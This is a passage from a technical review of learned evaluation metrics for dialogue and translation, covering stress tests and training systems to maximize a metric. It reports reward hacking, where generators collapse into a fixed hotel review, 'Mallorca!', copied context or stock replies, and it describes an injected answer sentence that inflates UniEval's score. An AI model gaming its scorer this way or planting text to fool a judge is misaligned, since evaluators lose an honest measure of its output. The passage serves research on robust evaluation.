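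All five hidden sets contained ratings of replies or short dialogue segments. FED and Persona-Eval were among the public sets, so the contest never tested a metric on unseen ratings of whole conversations. In *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, the report on the next contest, Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) noted that still very few researchers had tested how well metrics hold up across different domains and qualities.

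### ACCENT: checking replies against knowledge about events

The DEAM team examined 50 poor conversations from FED and DSTC9 and found that the main type of error DEAM's edits didn't cover was replies that make no sense. The team wrote that imitating such errors would mostly require outside knowledge. A year later, some of the same researchers presented a metric that uses such knowledge.

*ACCENT* (Ghazarian, Shao and colleagues, 2023) checks whether the events in a reply fit together. In one example, a chatbot suggests that someone who likes to paint needs an oxygen mask. In another, a user describes a car accident and the chatbot replies, "That is interesting!"

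Instead of ConceptNet, ACCENT uses ATOMIC, a knowledge graph made up largely of links between events. It records, for example, that someone who exercises in the gym may then run out of steam. Scoring a reply takes three steps:

1. A language model extracts pairs of events and the relation between them, such as (likes to paint, needs, to get an oxygen mask). Both events may come from the reply, or one may come from the utterance before it.
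2. COMET, a language model trained on ATOMIC, receives the first event and the relation and generates ten likely second events. For painting, these might include getting a paint brush.
3. ACCENT measures how similar the second event in the reply is to each of the ten and keeps the highest similarity. The reply's score is the average over all its pairs.

Unlike GRADE, ACCENT takes the type of relation into account. COMET can also handle events that aren't in ATOMIC. But a sensible event gets a low score if it doesn't resemble any of the ten that COMET generates.

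To test ACCENT, the team had three people rate how well the events in each reply fit common sense. On 100 test replies, ACCENT's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.30 with the average ratings. A metric that combines neural features with counts of ConceptNet links between the reply and the context reached 0.01. On a second set of 100 replies, taken from conversations between people and chatbots, the correlation was 0.22 for ACCENT and 0.16 for the other metric. Because the samples are small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.30 runs from about 0.1 to 0.5.

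Extracting the events is ACCENT's weakest step. When people did it instead of the language model, the correlation on the first set rose from 0.30 to 0.42. Two of the three alternative models for measuring similarity lowered the correlation to 0.19 and 0.12. The correlation also fell to 0.19 when ACCENT used only events within the reply, so comparing the reply with the previous utterance helps.

ACCENT uses only the response and the utterance just before it, so it can catch a tactless response to an accident but not a chatbot that forgets the accident ten turns later.

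### SKG-Eval: a graph of what the chatbot has said

*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) addresses that kind of error with a graph that grows during the conversation. All of the graph's facts come from the conversation, so it is a record of what the chatbot has claimed.

After each turn, a language model extracts facts in the form subject, relation, object. The program adds them to the graph and merges names that mean nearly the same thing. From then on, fixed rules and measures of similarity produce three scores between 0 and 1:

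- **Relevance** measures how similar the reply is to the user's question, and to a reference answer if there is one.
- **Consistency** measures how well the new facts connect to the existing graph. A new concept counts fully if a fact links it to an earlier one, less if the two are merely similar, and least if it has no connection.
- **Logic** starts at 1 and falls when a new fact conflicts with an old one. The rules look for negations, opposites such as "increases" and "decreases", different numbers, and different values where only one can be true, such as a birthplace.

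For ordinary conversation, the program combines them as

turn score = 0.5 × relevance + 0.2 × consistency + 0.3 × logic

If the logic score is below 0.60, the program treats the turn as a contradiction and caps the turn's score at 0.40, below the pass mark of 0.60.

Shil and Samui illustrate the method with a conversation about breakfast. The last column below applies the formula to their scores, before any cap.

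| Turn | Extracted fact | Relevance | Consistency | Logic | Turn score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skipping breakfast slows metabolism | 0.88 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 2 | Skipping breakfast triggers conservation mode | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Carbohydrates are the preferred fuel source | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 4 | Skipping breakfast has no effect on metabolic rate | 0.80 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.615 |

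In turn 4, the program finds the old fact about skipping breakfast and compares it with the new one. "Metabolic rate" is similar to "metabolism", and only the new relation contains a negation ("no"), so the negation rule reports a conflict with 0.95 confidence, which leaves a logic score of 0.05. The reply is relevant and well connected, so its turn score of 0.615 would still pass, but the cap lowers it to 0.40. The program then reports the two conflicting facts and the rule that detected the conflict.

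The score for the whole conversation is an average that gives later turns more weight, plus a term for the trend. In this example, the average is 0.71 and the scores fall by about 0.19 per turn, which gives a final score of about 0.53.

The scoring of turn 3 doesn't follow the paper's own rules. The turn's logic score of 0.55 is below 0.60, so the cap should apply, but Shil and Samui let the turn pass. With the cap, the conversation would score about 0.42. However, the rules are supposed to compare only facts that share a subject or object, and the fact about carbohydrates shares neither with the earlier ones. Under that restriction, turn 3 should lose no points for logic, and the conversation would score about 0.57.

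The program makes an exception when the user asks for a change, with words such as "replace" or "instead", but not when a chatbot corrects its own mistake. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant first says that compound interest grows linearly and later says, correctly, that it grows exponentially. SKG-Eval reports the contradiction but penalizes the correct statement.

### Does SKG-Eval agree with people?

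Shil and Samui tested SKG-Eval on conversations from MultiChallenge, a set of long and difficult tasks for chatbots, and MT-Bench, a set of shorter ones. On MultiChallenge, its scores for whole conversations had a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with human ratings, compared with 0.61 for OpenAI's GPT-4o given the earlier turns. On MT-Bench, the figures were 0.73 and 0.66. Replacing SKG-Eval's contradiction rules with a neural network that detects contradictions lowered its MultiChallenge correlation to 0.65.

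These correlations are much higher than those on DSTC9, but the way the human ratings were collected favors SKG-Eval. Where no ratings existed, three annotators rated a random sample of conversations, whose size the paper doesn't give. Their instructions were to consider local relevance, historical consistency and logical coherence, which are the metric's own three scores, and to emphasize contradictions. GPT-4o's instructions mentioned consistency only briefly and asked for a whole-number rating of the latest reply, not of the conversation. The comparison therefore shows that SKG-Eval measures what its designers asked people to look for, but not that it would agree as closely with people who rate conversations in their own way.

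GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so the results don't show whether SKG-Eval would beat a current model with better instructions. SKG-Eval is cheaper, though, at $0.71 per 1,000 turns compared with $27.10 for GPT-4o when given the earlier turns. It also always gives the same score for the same extracted facts.

A second test used six short conversations that Shil and Samui wrote themselves, five with an error and one with a legitimate change. On a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, SKG-Eval scored 80 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 60. Each conversation tests a particular rule or filter in the metric, so a good result is not surprising. Shil and Samui also count "I sweep the kitchen floor" after "I wash dirty dishes" as an error, although the same person can do both.

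The two researchers also had six language models take part in these conversations. SKG-Eval ranked the models in the same order as people did, though third and fourth place were only 0.001 apart (0.742 and 0.741). The paper gives a Kendall correlation of 0.73 for a language model used as a judge, but the scores it lists for that judge work out to 0.33. The correct figure would make SKG-Eval look better by comparison, but the mistake is a reason for caution about the paper's other numbers.

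The method also depends on about 40 hand-set numbers, including the cap and the confidence assigned to each rule. Shil and Samui say they fixed these before the experiments and didn't adjust them for each test. A different kind of conversation might need different values, and the list of opposites would need new entries for technical subjects. As with ACCENT, most errors come from the language model that extracts the facts. If the model misses a claim or splits it into fragments, the rules may have nothing to compare.

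## Tests that look for errors the metrics miss, 2019 to 2026

A metric's correlation with human ratings shows how well it does overall, but not which errors it misses. If an error is rare in the rated texts, a metric can miss it every time and still correlate well. Researchers therefore also run stress tests. They damage a good text in a known way and check whether the score falls, or they change it harmlessly and check whether the score stays the same. These tests need few new ratings because the researchers already know whether the score should fall.

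Metrics such as BLEURT were also trained on automatically damaged text, so the interpretation of a stress test result depends on whether the metric's training data included the same kind of damage.

### ADEM's nearly constant scores

In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai and colleagues used Twitter replies that people had rated at least 4 out of 5 on average. They altered the replies, or replaced them all with one stock sentence, and compared ADEM's scores before and after.

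| Reply | ADEM's average score | Share scored above the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.75 | – |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64% |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 2.83 | 68% |
| Word order reversed | 2.75 | 49% |
| Everything but nouns removed | 2.73 | 51% |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% |

Reversing the words of a reply raised ADEM's score about as often as it lowered it. ADEM's training had included no scrambled sentences.

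ADEM's scores also barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.34 on a five-point scale. Lowe and colleagues, who built ADEM, had noticed its tendency to avoid extreme scores and blamed the squared-error loss, which favors predictions near the middle when the right score is uncertain. If a reply is equally likely to deserve a 1 or a 5, predicting 3 always gives a squared error of 4, while predicting 5 gives either 0 or 16, an average of 8. Sai and colleagues instead blame ADEM's formula, which multiplies the vectors of the context, reference and reply. They argue that this pushes the reply vectors close together. Their explanation is less convincing, since training could have spread the scores out by making the weights larger.

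ADEM's formula makes it easy to exploit. With the context and reference fixed, the score is a linear function of the reply's vector, so an attacker can calculate which vector would score highest and look for a sentence close to it. Sai and colleagues searched a collection of 470,000 tweets for high-scoring replies. ADEM gave the best ones an average of 3.93, compared with 2.75 for the original replies, but people gave ADEM's top choices an average of only 1.9. In one conversation, where a speaker was getting over a cold, ADEM gave 2.9 to a reply with good wishes for a recovery and 3.9 to one offering something autographed.

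### BLEURT and changed meanings

Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, tested 25 metrics on six tasks, including translation, summarization and dialogue. They wrote 34 templates for altering a text, most of which damage one particular quality. Fifteen computer science graduates then rated how serious each type of alteration was, from 0 to 10. The team compared the two changes in score, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

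deviation = change in human score − change in metric score

Suppose people give the insertion of "not" a penalty of 8, which lowers the human score by 0.8, while the metric's score falls only from 0.9 to 0.8. The deviation is then −0.8 − (−0.1) = −0.7, which means the metric greatly underestimates the damage.

Negations, antonyms, and wrong names and numbers change a translation's meaning, but BLEURT penalized them much less than people did. It was better at detecting jumbled words, as in "We badminton every evening play."

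This is almost the reverse of what BLEURT's synthetic training would suggest. That training damages sentences by mask-filling, back-translation and word dropping. None of these deliberately shuffles words, but mask-filling can easily replace one name or number with another. The labels may explain the result. Shuffling sharply lowers BLEU and some forms of ROUGE, whereas only the entailment signal directly measures contradiction. Training on examples of an error helps little if most of their labels treat it as minor.

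None of the dialogue metrics adequately penalized generic replies such as "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" These metrics included DEB, whose fine-tuning data probably contained few generic wrong replies. The graduates penalized such replies because a chatbot that uses them constantly is annoying. The test is therefore a little unfair to metrics that score one reply at a time, since they can't measure how often a chatbot uses such replies.

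The deviation also depends on how spread out a metric's scores are. A metric that always scores the damaged text lower, but only slightly, gets a poor result.

### Dialogue metrics that reward repetition

In *Explaining Dialogue Evaluation Metrics using Adversarial Behavioral Analysis*, Khalid and Lee (2022) altered replies in 12 ways, with 100 examples of each per data set. They counted an error whenever a metric failed to respond as it should, which usually meant lowering its score. The table gives error rates on DailyDialog for three metrics. DialogRPT was trained on Reddit votes and reply counts, and on distinguishing human replies from random ones. The other two, from a set called Pang-Evaluation, are a coherence score that uses GPT-2 and a consistency score that uses a network trained to detect contradictions.

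| Altered reply | DialogRPT | Coherence score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes from elsewhere | 30% | 46% | 45% |
| Contradicts the conversation | 78% | 26% | 32% |
| Begins by repeating the other speaker's answer | 98% | 1% | 74% |
| Is dull or generic | 48% | 78% | 67% |

The training data explain much of this pattern. DialogRPT was trained to recognize random replies, but not contradictions or repetition. It did best on replies from elsewhere, especially on Reddit, where its error rate was only 13 percent. The consistency score, which was trained on contradictions, missed about 30 percent of them in each of the three sets of casual conversations, while DialogRPT missed 72 to 87 percent.

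On DailyDialog, the coherence score failed to treat a natural paraphrase like the original in 87 percent of cases. Its low error rates on damaged replies may therefore partly reflect a tendency to mark down any change.

Khalid and Lee also tested three versions of a metric for task-oriented conversations, such as booking a hotel. They failed at least 93 percent of the tests in which contradictions, wrong pronouns or unrelated replies should have lowered the score. But they failed at most 10 percent of the tests in which a natural paraphrase should have left the score unchanged. A metric whose score hardly ever moves would produce this pattern, so a stress test should include harmless changes as well as damaging ones.

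Some of the errors come from the test itself. Khalid and Lee checked 250 altered conversations by hand and found that the alteration had worked as intended in only 84 percent. They didn't test GRADE, but it seems to have the same weakness as DialogRPT, since it gave a high score to the customer who repeated a question about a plane ticket. GRADE's training had no deliberate examples of copying either.

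### Blind spots in model-based metrics

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, used a simpler rule. A metric failed if its average score didn't fall when they damaged the text being scored. When they increased the damage in steps, the score had to keep falling. For translation, they took 1,000 German sentences that two people had each translated into English, and used one translation as the reference and the other as the text to damage and score.

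BLEURT did well by this standard. It passed the negation test, on which Sai, Dixit and colleagues had found it weak. Both results can be true because, under He and colleagues' rule, a metric passes if its average score drops even slightly.

BLEURT handled repetition less well. A test by He and colleagues added 10, 20 or 30 copies of each translation's last four words to its end. BLEURT's average score fell from 0.716 to 0.666 with 10 copies, but rose to 0.683 with 20 and 0.689 with 30. With 30 copies, or about 120 useless words, the average was less than 4 percent below the original. None of BLEURT's methods for making synthetic training data deliberately repeats phrases, although its designers had named repetition as a typical error of text generators.

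BLEURT's training data included text with missing words, and BLEURT isn't among the metrics that failed when He and colleagues cut off the end of a text. BERTScore failed this test on summaries. Its recall fell as the summary got shorter, but its precision rose, because the beginnings of two summaries of the same article tend to match better than their endings. The two changes canceled out in the F-score.

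He and colleagues also used a program to search for word changes that BERTScore would not penalize. In one sentence, changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" raised the score slightly. The pattern didn't hold across the whole data set, but it matters for BLEURT because BLEURT was trained to predict BERTScore.

Another metric, UniEval, scores summaries by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about them. He and colleagues replaced the summary with "Answer: Yes, this is a really coherent and consistent summary." UniEval gave this sentence 0.884 overall, compared with 0.864 for real summaries, even though it has nothing to do with any article. UniEval was trained on artificially constructed good and bad examples, but He and colleagues note that it was never trained to follow instructions. They think the language model tends to keep its answer consistent with the text before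 it. ROUGE easily detects the trick because the sentence shares few words with the reference.

### Training a translation system to maximize BLEURT

In a stress test, researchers choose the errors. They can also train a system to get the highest possible score from a metric and see what it produces. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this with BLEURT-20 and several other metrics in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*.

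They began with ordinary translation systems and continued with minimum risk training. For each source sentence, the system produces 12 candidate translations and the metric scores them. Training then tries to minimize

risk = Σ over candidates (probability of the candidate × its loss)

where a candidate with a high metric score has a low loss. Suppose there are only two candidates, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and scores of 0.7 and 0.8. The expected score is 0.74. If training reverses the probabilities, it rises to 0.76. Over thousands of steps, the system shifts toward whatever the metric prefers.

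In English-to-German translation, BLEURT's average score rose by 15 percent while the translations became useless and BLEU fell to zero. The system's most frequent output was a clumsy German review praising a hotel's location and staff, which it produced for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. It produced a nearly identical version for another 386. BLEURT scored the review at 0.83 when the reference was a wish for sunshine, and at 0.90 when the reference was the letter "a".

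Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the translation system's own training data, which contained many similar reviews. The system produced such sentences easily, and because BLEURT scored them highly, training made them increasingly likely. Yan and colleagues suspect BLEURT gave the high scores because its synthetic data added noise and its training texts shared the same imbalance, but they didn't test this. In the original BLEURT, all three kinds of damage start from the reference, so none is designed to pair it with a fluent sentence about something else. That gap could have contributed, but BLEURT-20 is a later model trained differently, so it may not be the cause.

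Metrics trained without synthetic data can also fail this way. One example is BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns it. When Yan and colleagues tuned a German-to-English translation system to maximize BARTScore, the system began to output "Mallorca!" over and over.

BLEURT caused no such collapse when the target language was English, where its score peaked within 550 training steps, compared with 5,750 for English to German. BLEURT was trained on more English data, which perhaps left fewer bad sentences with high scores to find.

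Yan and colleagues propose two remedies. One adds the ordinary translation loss, which rewards the system for giving a high probability to each word of the human translation:

total loss = λ × metric loss + (1 − λ) × word loss

A fixed hotel review scores very poorly on the word loss. Results were best with λ at 0.4 or 0.6. The other remedy is to maximize BLEURT together with either BERTScore or COMET, a learned translation metric (unrelated to the language model of the same name in ACCENT). A sentence then has to score well on two metrics that are unlikely to share a flaw.

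The researchers measured the variety of the outputs by their entropy, which is highest when every output is different. For 3,003 different sentences it is log₂(3,003), or 11.55. The human translations and both combinations of metrics reached this value, while BLEURT alone gave 6.58, equivalent to about 96 equally frequent sentences. The combinations therefore removed the repeated sentences. It is less certain that they also improved the translations, because Yan and colleagues judged quality with other metrics, not human ratings. They note that their method can't reveal a flaw that all the metrics share.

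### Chatbots that maximize a dialogue metric

In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment with BlenderBot. They used each metric's score as the reward, repeated the training ten times, and kept the run with the highest score. The chatbot ended up copying the conversation, giving one fixed reply to everything, or filling a template with words from the context.

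On DailyDialog, the fixed reply "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" averaged 0.985 on the metric MAUDE, compared with 0.898 for human replies. Copying the context also scored higher than human replies, with 9.4 against 7.9 on the full version of USR. This would be expected from a metric that mainly checks whether the topic matches, since nothing is closer to the topic than the conversation itself.

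GRADE wasn't in the experiment, but USR had about the same average correlation with ratings of single replies in the 2021 comparison. A respectable correlation therefore doesn't make a metric safe to use as a training target. A metric may score ordinary replies sensibly and still overrate a few strange ones. Human-rated data sets seldom contain those strange replies, but a system trained to maximize the metric will tend to find them.

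### Six levels of damage instead of human ratings

Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, tested whether damaged text could replace human ratings when comparing metrics. They had language models rewrite reference texts at six levels, from a harmless paraphrase (0) to severe invented content (5). A good metric should give lower scores at higher levels, so they calculated the Spearman correlation between each metric's scores and the levels, then reversed the sign. They also correlated each metric's scores with human ratings of real outputs and checked whether the two methods ranked the metrics alike.

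Their results for four versions of BLEURT show how this works. The texts are answers to questions about the Czech Republic, translated into English.

| Version | Correlation with human ratings | With Llama 4 Scout's damage levels | With Qwen 3's damage levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-tiny | 0.608 | 0.436 | 0.251 |
| BLEURT-20 (smaller version) | 0.595 | 0.365 | 0.339 |
| BLEURT-large | 0.536 | 0.292 | 0.114 |
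| BLEURT-base | 0.474 | 0.119 | 0.081 |

On text damaged by Llama, the four versions rank in the same order as they do in the human ratings, so the Spearman correlation between the two columns is 1. The top two swap places on text damaged by Qwen, which lowers the correlation to 0.8. Eigler and colleagues call this figure the meta-correlation, and it concerns only the ranking of metrics. The underlying correlations are much lower on damaged text, so they don't indicate how closely a metric agrees with people.

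The full study used 28 versions of seven metrics. It tried three language models, each with and without examples in the instructions. The table gives the range of meta-correlations for each task.

| Task | Meta-correlation |
|---|---|
| Answers in Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian | 0.61 to 0.96 |
| The same answers in English translation | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| English reading comprehension | 0.21 to 0.87 |
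| News summaries | about 0 to 0.83 |
| Translation, Czech to Ukrainian | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Translation, four other language pairs | mostly 0.3 to 0.5 |

Damaged text can therefore rank metrics well for question answering, but it is a poor substitute for human ratings in translation. The high values for Czech-to-Ukrainian are partly an artifact, because the standard ROUGE software discards most Cyrillic letters. ROUGE therefore did badly in both tests, which made the rankings easier to match. Eigler and colleagues say the English-to-Czech result is weak because the systems for that pair are uniformly good and so hard to rank. But the result for English-to-Icelandic, where they say quality varies more, was hardly any better.

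The 28 versions are also less varied than they sound, since four settings of BLEU will usually rank close together. The best language model depends on the task. For reading comprehension without examples, Qwen 3 reached 0.87 and Llama 4 Scout 0.21. A researcher with no human ratings could not tell which model to trust. Eigler and colleagues accept that a new task or language may still need a small set of human ratings to check the method.

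### When the same damage trains and tests a metric

One stress test by He and colleagues replaces words one at a time with the guesses of a RoBERTa network. BLEURT passed, but its training had included nearly the same operation, with BERT filling in masked words. Passing is therefore weak evidence that BLEURT would detect a wrong word from a real translation system. The evidence is weaker still because the only metric that failed was a version of COMET that works without a reference.

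This circularity makes a pass less informative, but a failure is still as informative. When a metric misses a type of error that was in its training data, as BLEURT did with changed names and numbers, the problem is more serious than a gap in that data. The labels may be wrong, or there may be too few damaged examples.

Eigler and colleagues discuss circularity mainly as a problem for language-model judges, which might have an advantage if the same model had damaged the texts. They consider their own study safe because it includes no such judges. BLEURT could still have benefited from its training on damaged text, but there is little sign that it did. On the English answers, BLEURT-large's correlation with human ratings was 0.54, not far below the 0.62 to 0.63 for chrF, a formula that counts shared runs of letters. BLEURT-large's correlation with Llama 4 Scout's damage levels was only 0.29,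 while chrF's was about 0.5. The language models changed facts, whereas BLEURT's training mostly replaced or dropped words at random, so the two kinds of damage may have had little in common.

Automatically altered replies can also be too easy a test. In the paper that introduced DailyDialog++, Sai and colleagues tested RUBER and DEB on such replies. Both metrics handled most of the alterations well, although they had trouble with adversarial replies written by people.

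Developers can repair a known failure by adding examples of the same synthetic error to the training data, as several translation teams later did. The original test then measures only whether the metric has learned that error. A fair test of the repair needs errors from another source, such as human writers or real systems. He et al. acknowledge that their own synthetic errors cover real ones poorly. Real outputs also show how common each error is, and so how much missing it would affect the scores of actual systems.

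## Synthetic errors in translation metrics after BLEURT, 2021 to 2026

Every year, WMT collects new human ratings for the output of new translation systems. Designers of translation metrics can use these ratings to check whether training on synthetic data still helps on texts that didn't exist when they built the metric.

The ratings have also become more detailed. The older ones are scores from 0 to 100, mostly from people who aren't translation experts. Since 2020, WMT has also used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professionals mark each error in a translation and label it minor or major. A minor error generally adds 1 point to the translation's penalty and a major one adds 5, so a translation with two minor errors and one major error has a penalty of 7.

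BLEURT's synthetic labels came from other metrics and models. MQM's error penalties allow a new method, in which a program inserts errors into a translation and adds up their penalties to get the label.

### BLEURT-20: more languages and smaller copies

BLEURT-20 developed from experiments by Pu and colleagues with RemBERT, a 579-million-parameter relative of BERT pre-trained on 104 languages. They fine-tuned RemBERT on 479,000 rated translations into 12 languages, with English heavily overrepresented. Each language added to the fine-tuning data also improved the scoring of Japanese, Polish and Tamil, for which the metric had no ratings.

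A metric needs a large network to cover many languages. When Pu and colleagues pre-trained smaller networks on 18 languages instead of 104, all of them improved, and the smallest improved most. But large metrics require a lot of computation, which is a particular problem alongside a large translation system.

Their solution was distillation, in which a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the scores of a large one (the teacher). This requires many sentence pairs but no new ratings. The team made 80 million pairs by damaging Wikipedia sentences in 13 languages in the same three ways as BLEURT.

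The synthetic errors were as random as before, but the labels were better because they came from a teacher model trained on human ratings rather than from BLEU or ROUGE. The table shows how well a 12-layer student agreed with the 2020 ratings, using WMT's Kendall-style measure multiplied by 100.

| Training | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings only | 43.8 | 20.6 |
| Teacher's scores for WMT translations | 44.8 | 21.4 |
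| The same, plus synthetic pairs | 47.3 | 21.9 |
| The same, with separate students for groups of languages | 48.4 | 21.7 |
| *Teacher* | *52.3* | *22.5* |

For translations from English, the synthetic pairs raised scores more than any other step. A three-layer student scored 36.9 with human ratings alone, 34.8 with the teacher's scores for WMT translations, and 39.1 once the team added the synthetic pairs. The best 12-layer students came within 8 percent of the teacher's score with less than a third of its parameters. A student can still miss the same kinds of errors that its teacher misses.

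### SEScore: adding up penalties

SEScore is a reference-based metric whose training labels imitate MQM. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Xu, Tuan and colleagues, 2022) starts with ordinary sentences and adds up to five errors to each, one at a time. Each step inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps words, but cannot alter words that an earlier step changed.

After each step, an entailment model compares the new sentence with the previous one in both directions. If each implies the other with a probability of at least 0.9, the error is minor and costs 1 point. Otherwise it is severe and costs 5. Here is an invented example with two errors:

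| Step | Sentence | Old implies new | New implies old | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | She bought two tickets and a map. | – | – | – |
| Insert "of" | She bought two of tickets and a map. | 0.97 | 0.96 | −1 |
| Delete "and a map" | She bought two of tickets. | 0.98 | 0.05 | −5 |

The total is −6, and the network learns to predict this number from the first and last sentences. The deletion counts as severe only because the program checks entailment in both directions, and BLEURT's one-way entailment signal would have missed it.

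The rule wrongly counts a harmless synonym as a minor error, because every change lowers the score by at least 1 point. The entailment model is also unreliable on punctuation, which Xu and colleagues list among SEScore's weaknesses.

The next table shows segment-level Kendall correlations with expert ratings, averaged over four test sets (English to German and Chinese to English, from 2020 and 2021). A segment is usually a sentence or a short passage.

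| Metric | Trained on human ratings? | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | No | 0.137 |
| BLEURT | Yes | 0.144 |
| COMET | Yes | 0.189 |
| SEScore, every error costs 1 | No | 0.171 |
| SEScore | No | 0.195 |

SEScore did slightly better than COMET and much better than BLEURT, using only 120,000 original sentences per language. Most of its success comes from the synthetic errors. Comparing sentence vectors from the same kind of network without synthetic training gave 0.089. Training on errors of equal weight added 0.082, and using two severity levels added another 0.024.

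However, severity mattered more for ranking whole systems. On the Chinese-to-English data from 2020, the system-level Pearson correlation was −0.06 without severity levels and 0.68 with them.

SEScore depends partly on human ratings, because the team used a set of rated TED talks to choose which version of the trained network to keep.

### SEScore2: taking errors from real sentences

SEScore's errors came from language models, which may produce a narrow range of mistakes. *SESCORE2* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2022) took errors from real text instead. Its program finds a sentence similar to the original, lists the edits that would turn the original into that sentence, and applies up to five of them. The result usually reads naturally but has a different meaning.

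The severity check also changed. For an insertion or replacement, a multilingual model receives the sentence with the changed words hidden, together with a translation of the original. For example, if the Chinese source means "I like dogs" and the program has replaced "dogs" with "cats", the model should assign "cats" a low probability. The error is major if the probability of the new words is below 0.1. A deletion is major if it removes a word rare enough to be informative.

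Realistic errors were more useful than random ones. Inserting and replacing words from similar sentences gave more than twice the correlation of inserting and replacing random words.

Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned SEScore2 on about 409,000 older WMT ratings, all of news translations. The table shows Kendall correlations with expert ratings, averaged over English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translation.

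| Metric | News | TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.305 | 0.243 |
| SEScore | 0.273 | 0.235 |
| SEScore2 | 0.287 | 0.265 |
| SEScore2, fine-tuned on news ratings | 0.312 | 0.229 |

Fine-tuning on human ratings made the metric better on news but worse on talks, which is the domain drift that BLEURT's designers worried about. The ratings were of the older, non-expert kind, but that can't be the main problem, since they helped on news.

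The improvement from SEScore to SEScore2 is harder to attribute to any one change, because SEScore2 also uses a different network and about 40 times as many original English sentences.

### MISMATCH: predicting the type of error

In *MISMATCH*, Murugesan, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to classify errors before training it to score them. They defined 13 types of error, including wrong numbers, negation, missing information, repetition and events in the wrong order. For example, "Martha ate six apples" has a numerical error if the number in the reference is four.

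The team used templates to generate about 160,000 synthetic training examples, then fine-tuned the network separately on human judgments for seven tasks: summarization, image captions, question writing, translation, dialogue, turning data into text, and deciding whether one sentence entails another. The metric can therefore report a likely type of error along with its score.

The network identified the correct type in 98 percent of held-out synthetic examples. This is a weak test because the same templates produced the training and test examples.

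The paper reports that MISMATCH beat BLEURT on every language pair from WMT18 and WMT19, but in its own results MISMATCH lost on Gujarati and tied on Russian in 2019. The averages it gives for MISMATCH, 36.9 and 33.9, are also wrong. The individual results average 36.2 and 34.6, compared with 35.6 and 33.8 for BLEURT. This lead of less than one point is small, and it doesn't show that the error types are a better training signal, because MISMATCH takes the scores of about two dozen existing metrics as input, including BLEURT.

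The other metrics' scores, which the network takes as input, seem to account for much of its performance. Training on error types helped considerably in four of the seven tasks when the network saw only the texts. Murugesan and colleagues found that it gave only a small further improvement once the network also had those scores.

### MetricX: a few examples of each known failure

Google's MetricX relies mainly on human ratings and uses synthetic data only to correct particular weaknesses. The 2024 version, described in *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), is a 13-billion-parameter network that can compare a translation with the source text, a reference or both. It outputs a penalty from 0 to 25 on the MQM scale.

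The team trained it first on the older 0–100 ratings and then on a mixture of those and MQM ratings. In both stages they added synthetic examples of translation failures that are rare in WMT data, each with a fixed penalty or range of penalties. They needed only about one example of each type of failure per 100 ratings in the first stage and one per 5,000 in the second.

The table shows how often MetricX ranked a damaged translation below the undamaged one when trained with and without the synthetic examples. Both versions were trained on both kinds of human ratings. In the last row, the metric should rank a copy of the reference above a system's translation.

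| Type of example | How the team made it | Penalty | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No text | 25 | 54% | 97% |
| Gibberish | Random words in the right language | 25 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Fluent but unrelated | Reference for a different sentence | 25 | 92% | 99% |
| Missing content | One sentence, or the last 20–80% of the words, removed | 5–25 | 82% | 96% |
| Duplication | Translation repeated | 25 | 99.6% | 99.4% |
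| Missing punctuation | Final mark removed from the reference | 1 | 86% | 82% |
| Copy of the reference | Reference unchanged | 0 | 73% | 75% |

The gains are large for empty translations and missing content. They are larger still over a version trained only on MQM ratings in the second stage, which detected 81 percent of the unrelated sentences and 69 percent of the missing content. The team left the duplication examples out of training because the metric detected duplication without them.

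The punctuation examples didn't help. Juraska and colleagues suspect that the examples' labels are unreliable, because each label is correct only if the reference was perfect before the program removed the final punctuation mark.

The synthetic examples made almost no difference on ordinary translations. Segment-level accuracy, which is how often the metric ordered two translations of the same segment as experts did, rose by 0.4 points for English to German and 0.2 for Chinese to English (with improved references), and fell by 0.6 for English to Chinese. System-level accuracy changed by the equivalent of two pairs of systems at most. The team ran each experiment only once, so changes this small could easily be due to chance.

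This resembles the results for dialogue, where training on harder wrong replies raised accuracy on adversarial tests much more than correlation with human ratings. Ordinary test sets contain few empty or unrelated translations, so the repair to MetricX can't improve those results much, but it is still useful when someone trains a system to maximize the metric. The German hotel review that BLEURT wrongly scored highly was a fluent but unrelated sentence of this kind. The 99 percent may overstate the protection because the team made the test examples by the same method as the training examples.

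*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 2025 version, which keeps a small share of the synthetic examples but replaces the underlying network with Google's newer Gemma 3. On the 2024 expert ratings, its segment-level accuracy was 0.6 to 3.8 points higher than its predecessor's for all three language pairs. At system level, it was better for one pair and worse for two. The paper doesn't test how much the synthetic examples contribute to the new version.

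### Trained metrics and prompted models at WMT

For several years, the best trained metrics led WMT's segment-level rankings. In 2023, MetricX came second overall. Metrics based on general-purpose language models were already good at ranking systems, but dedicated trained metrics were best at scoring single segments. In 2024, MetricX-24 was among the top three.

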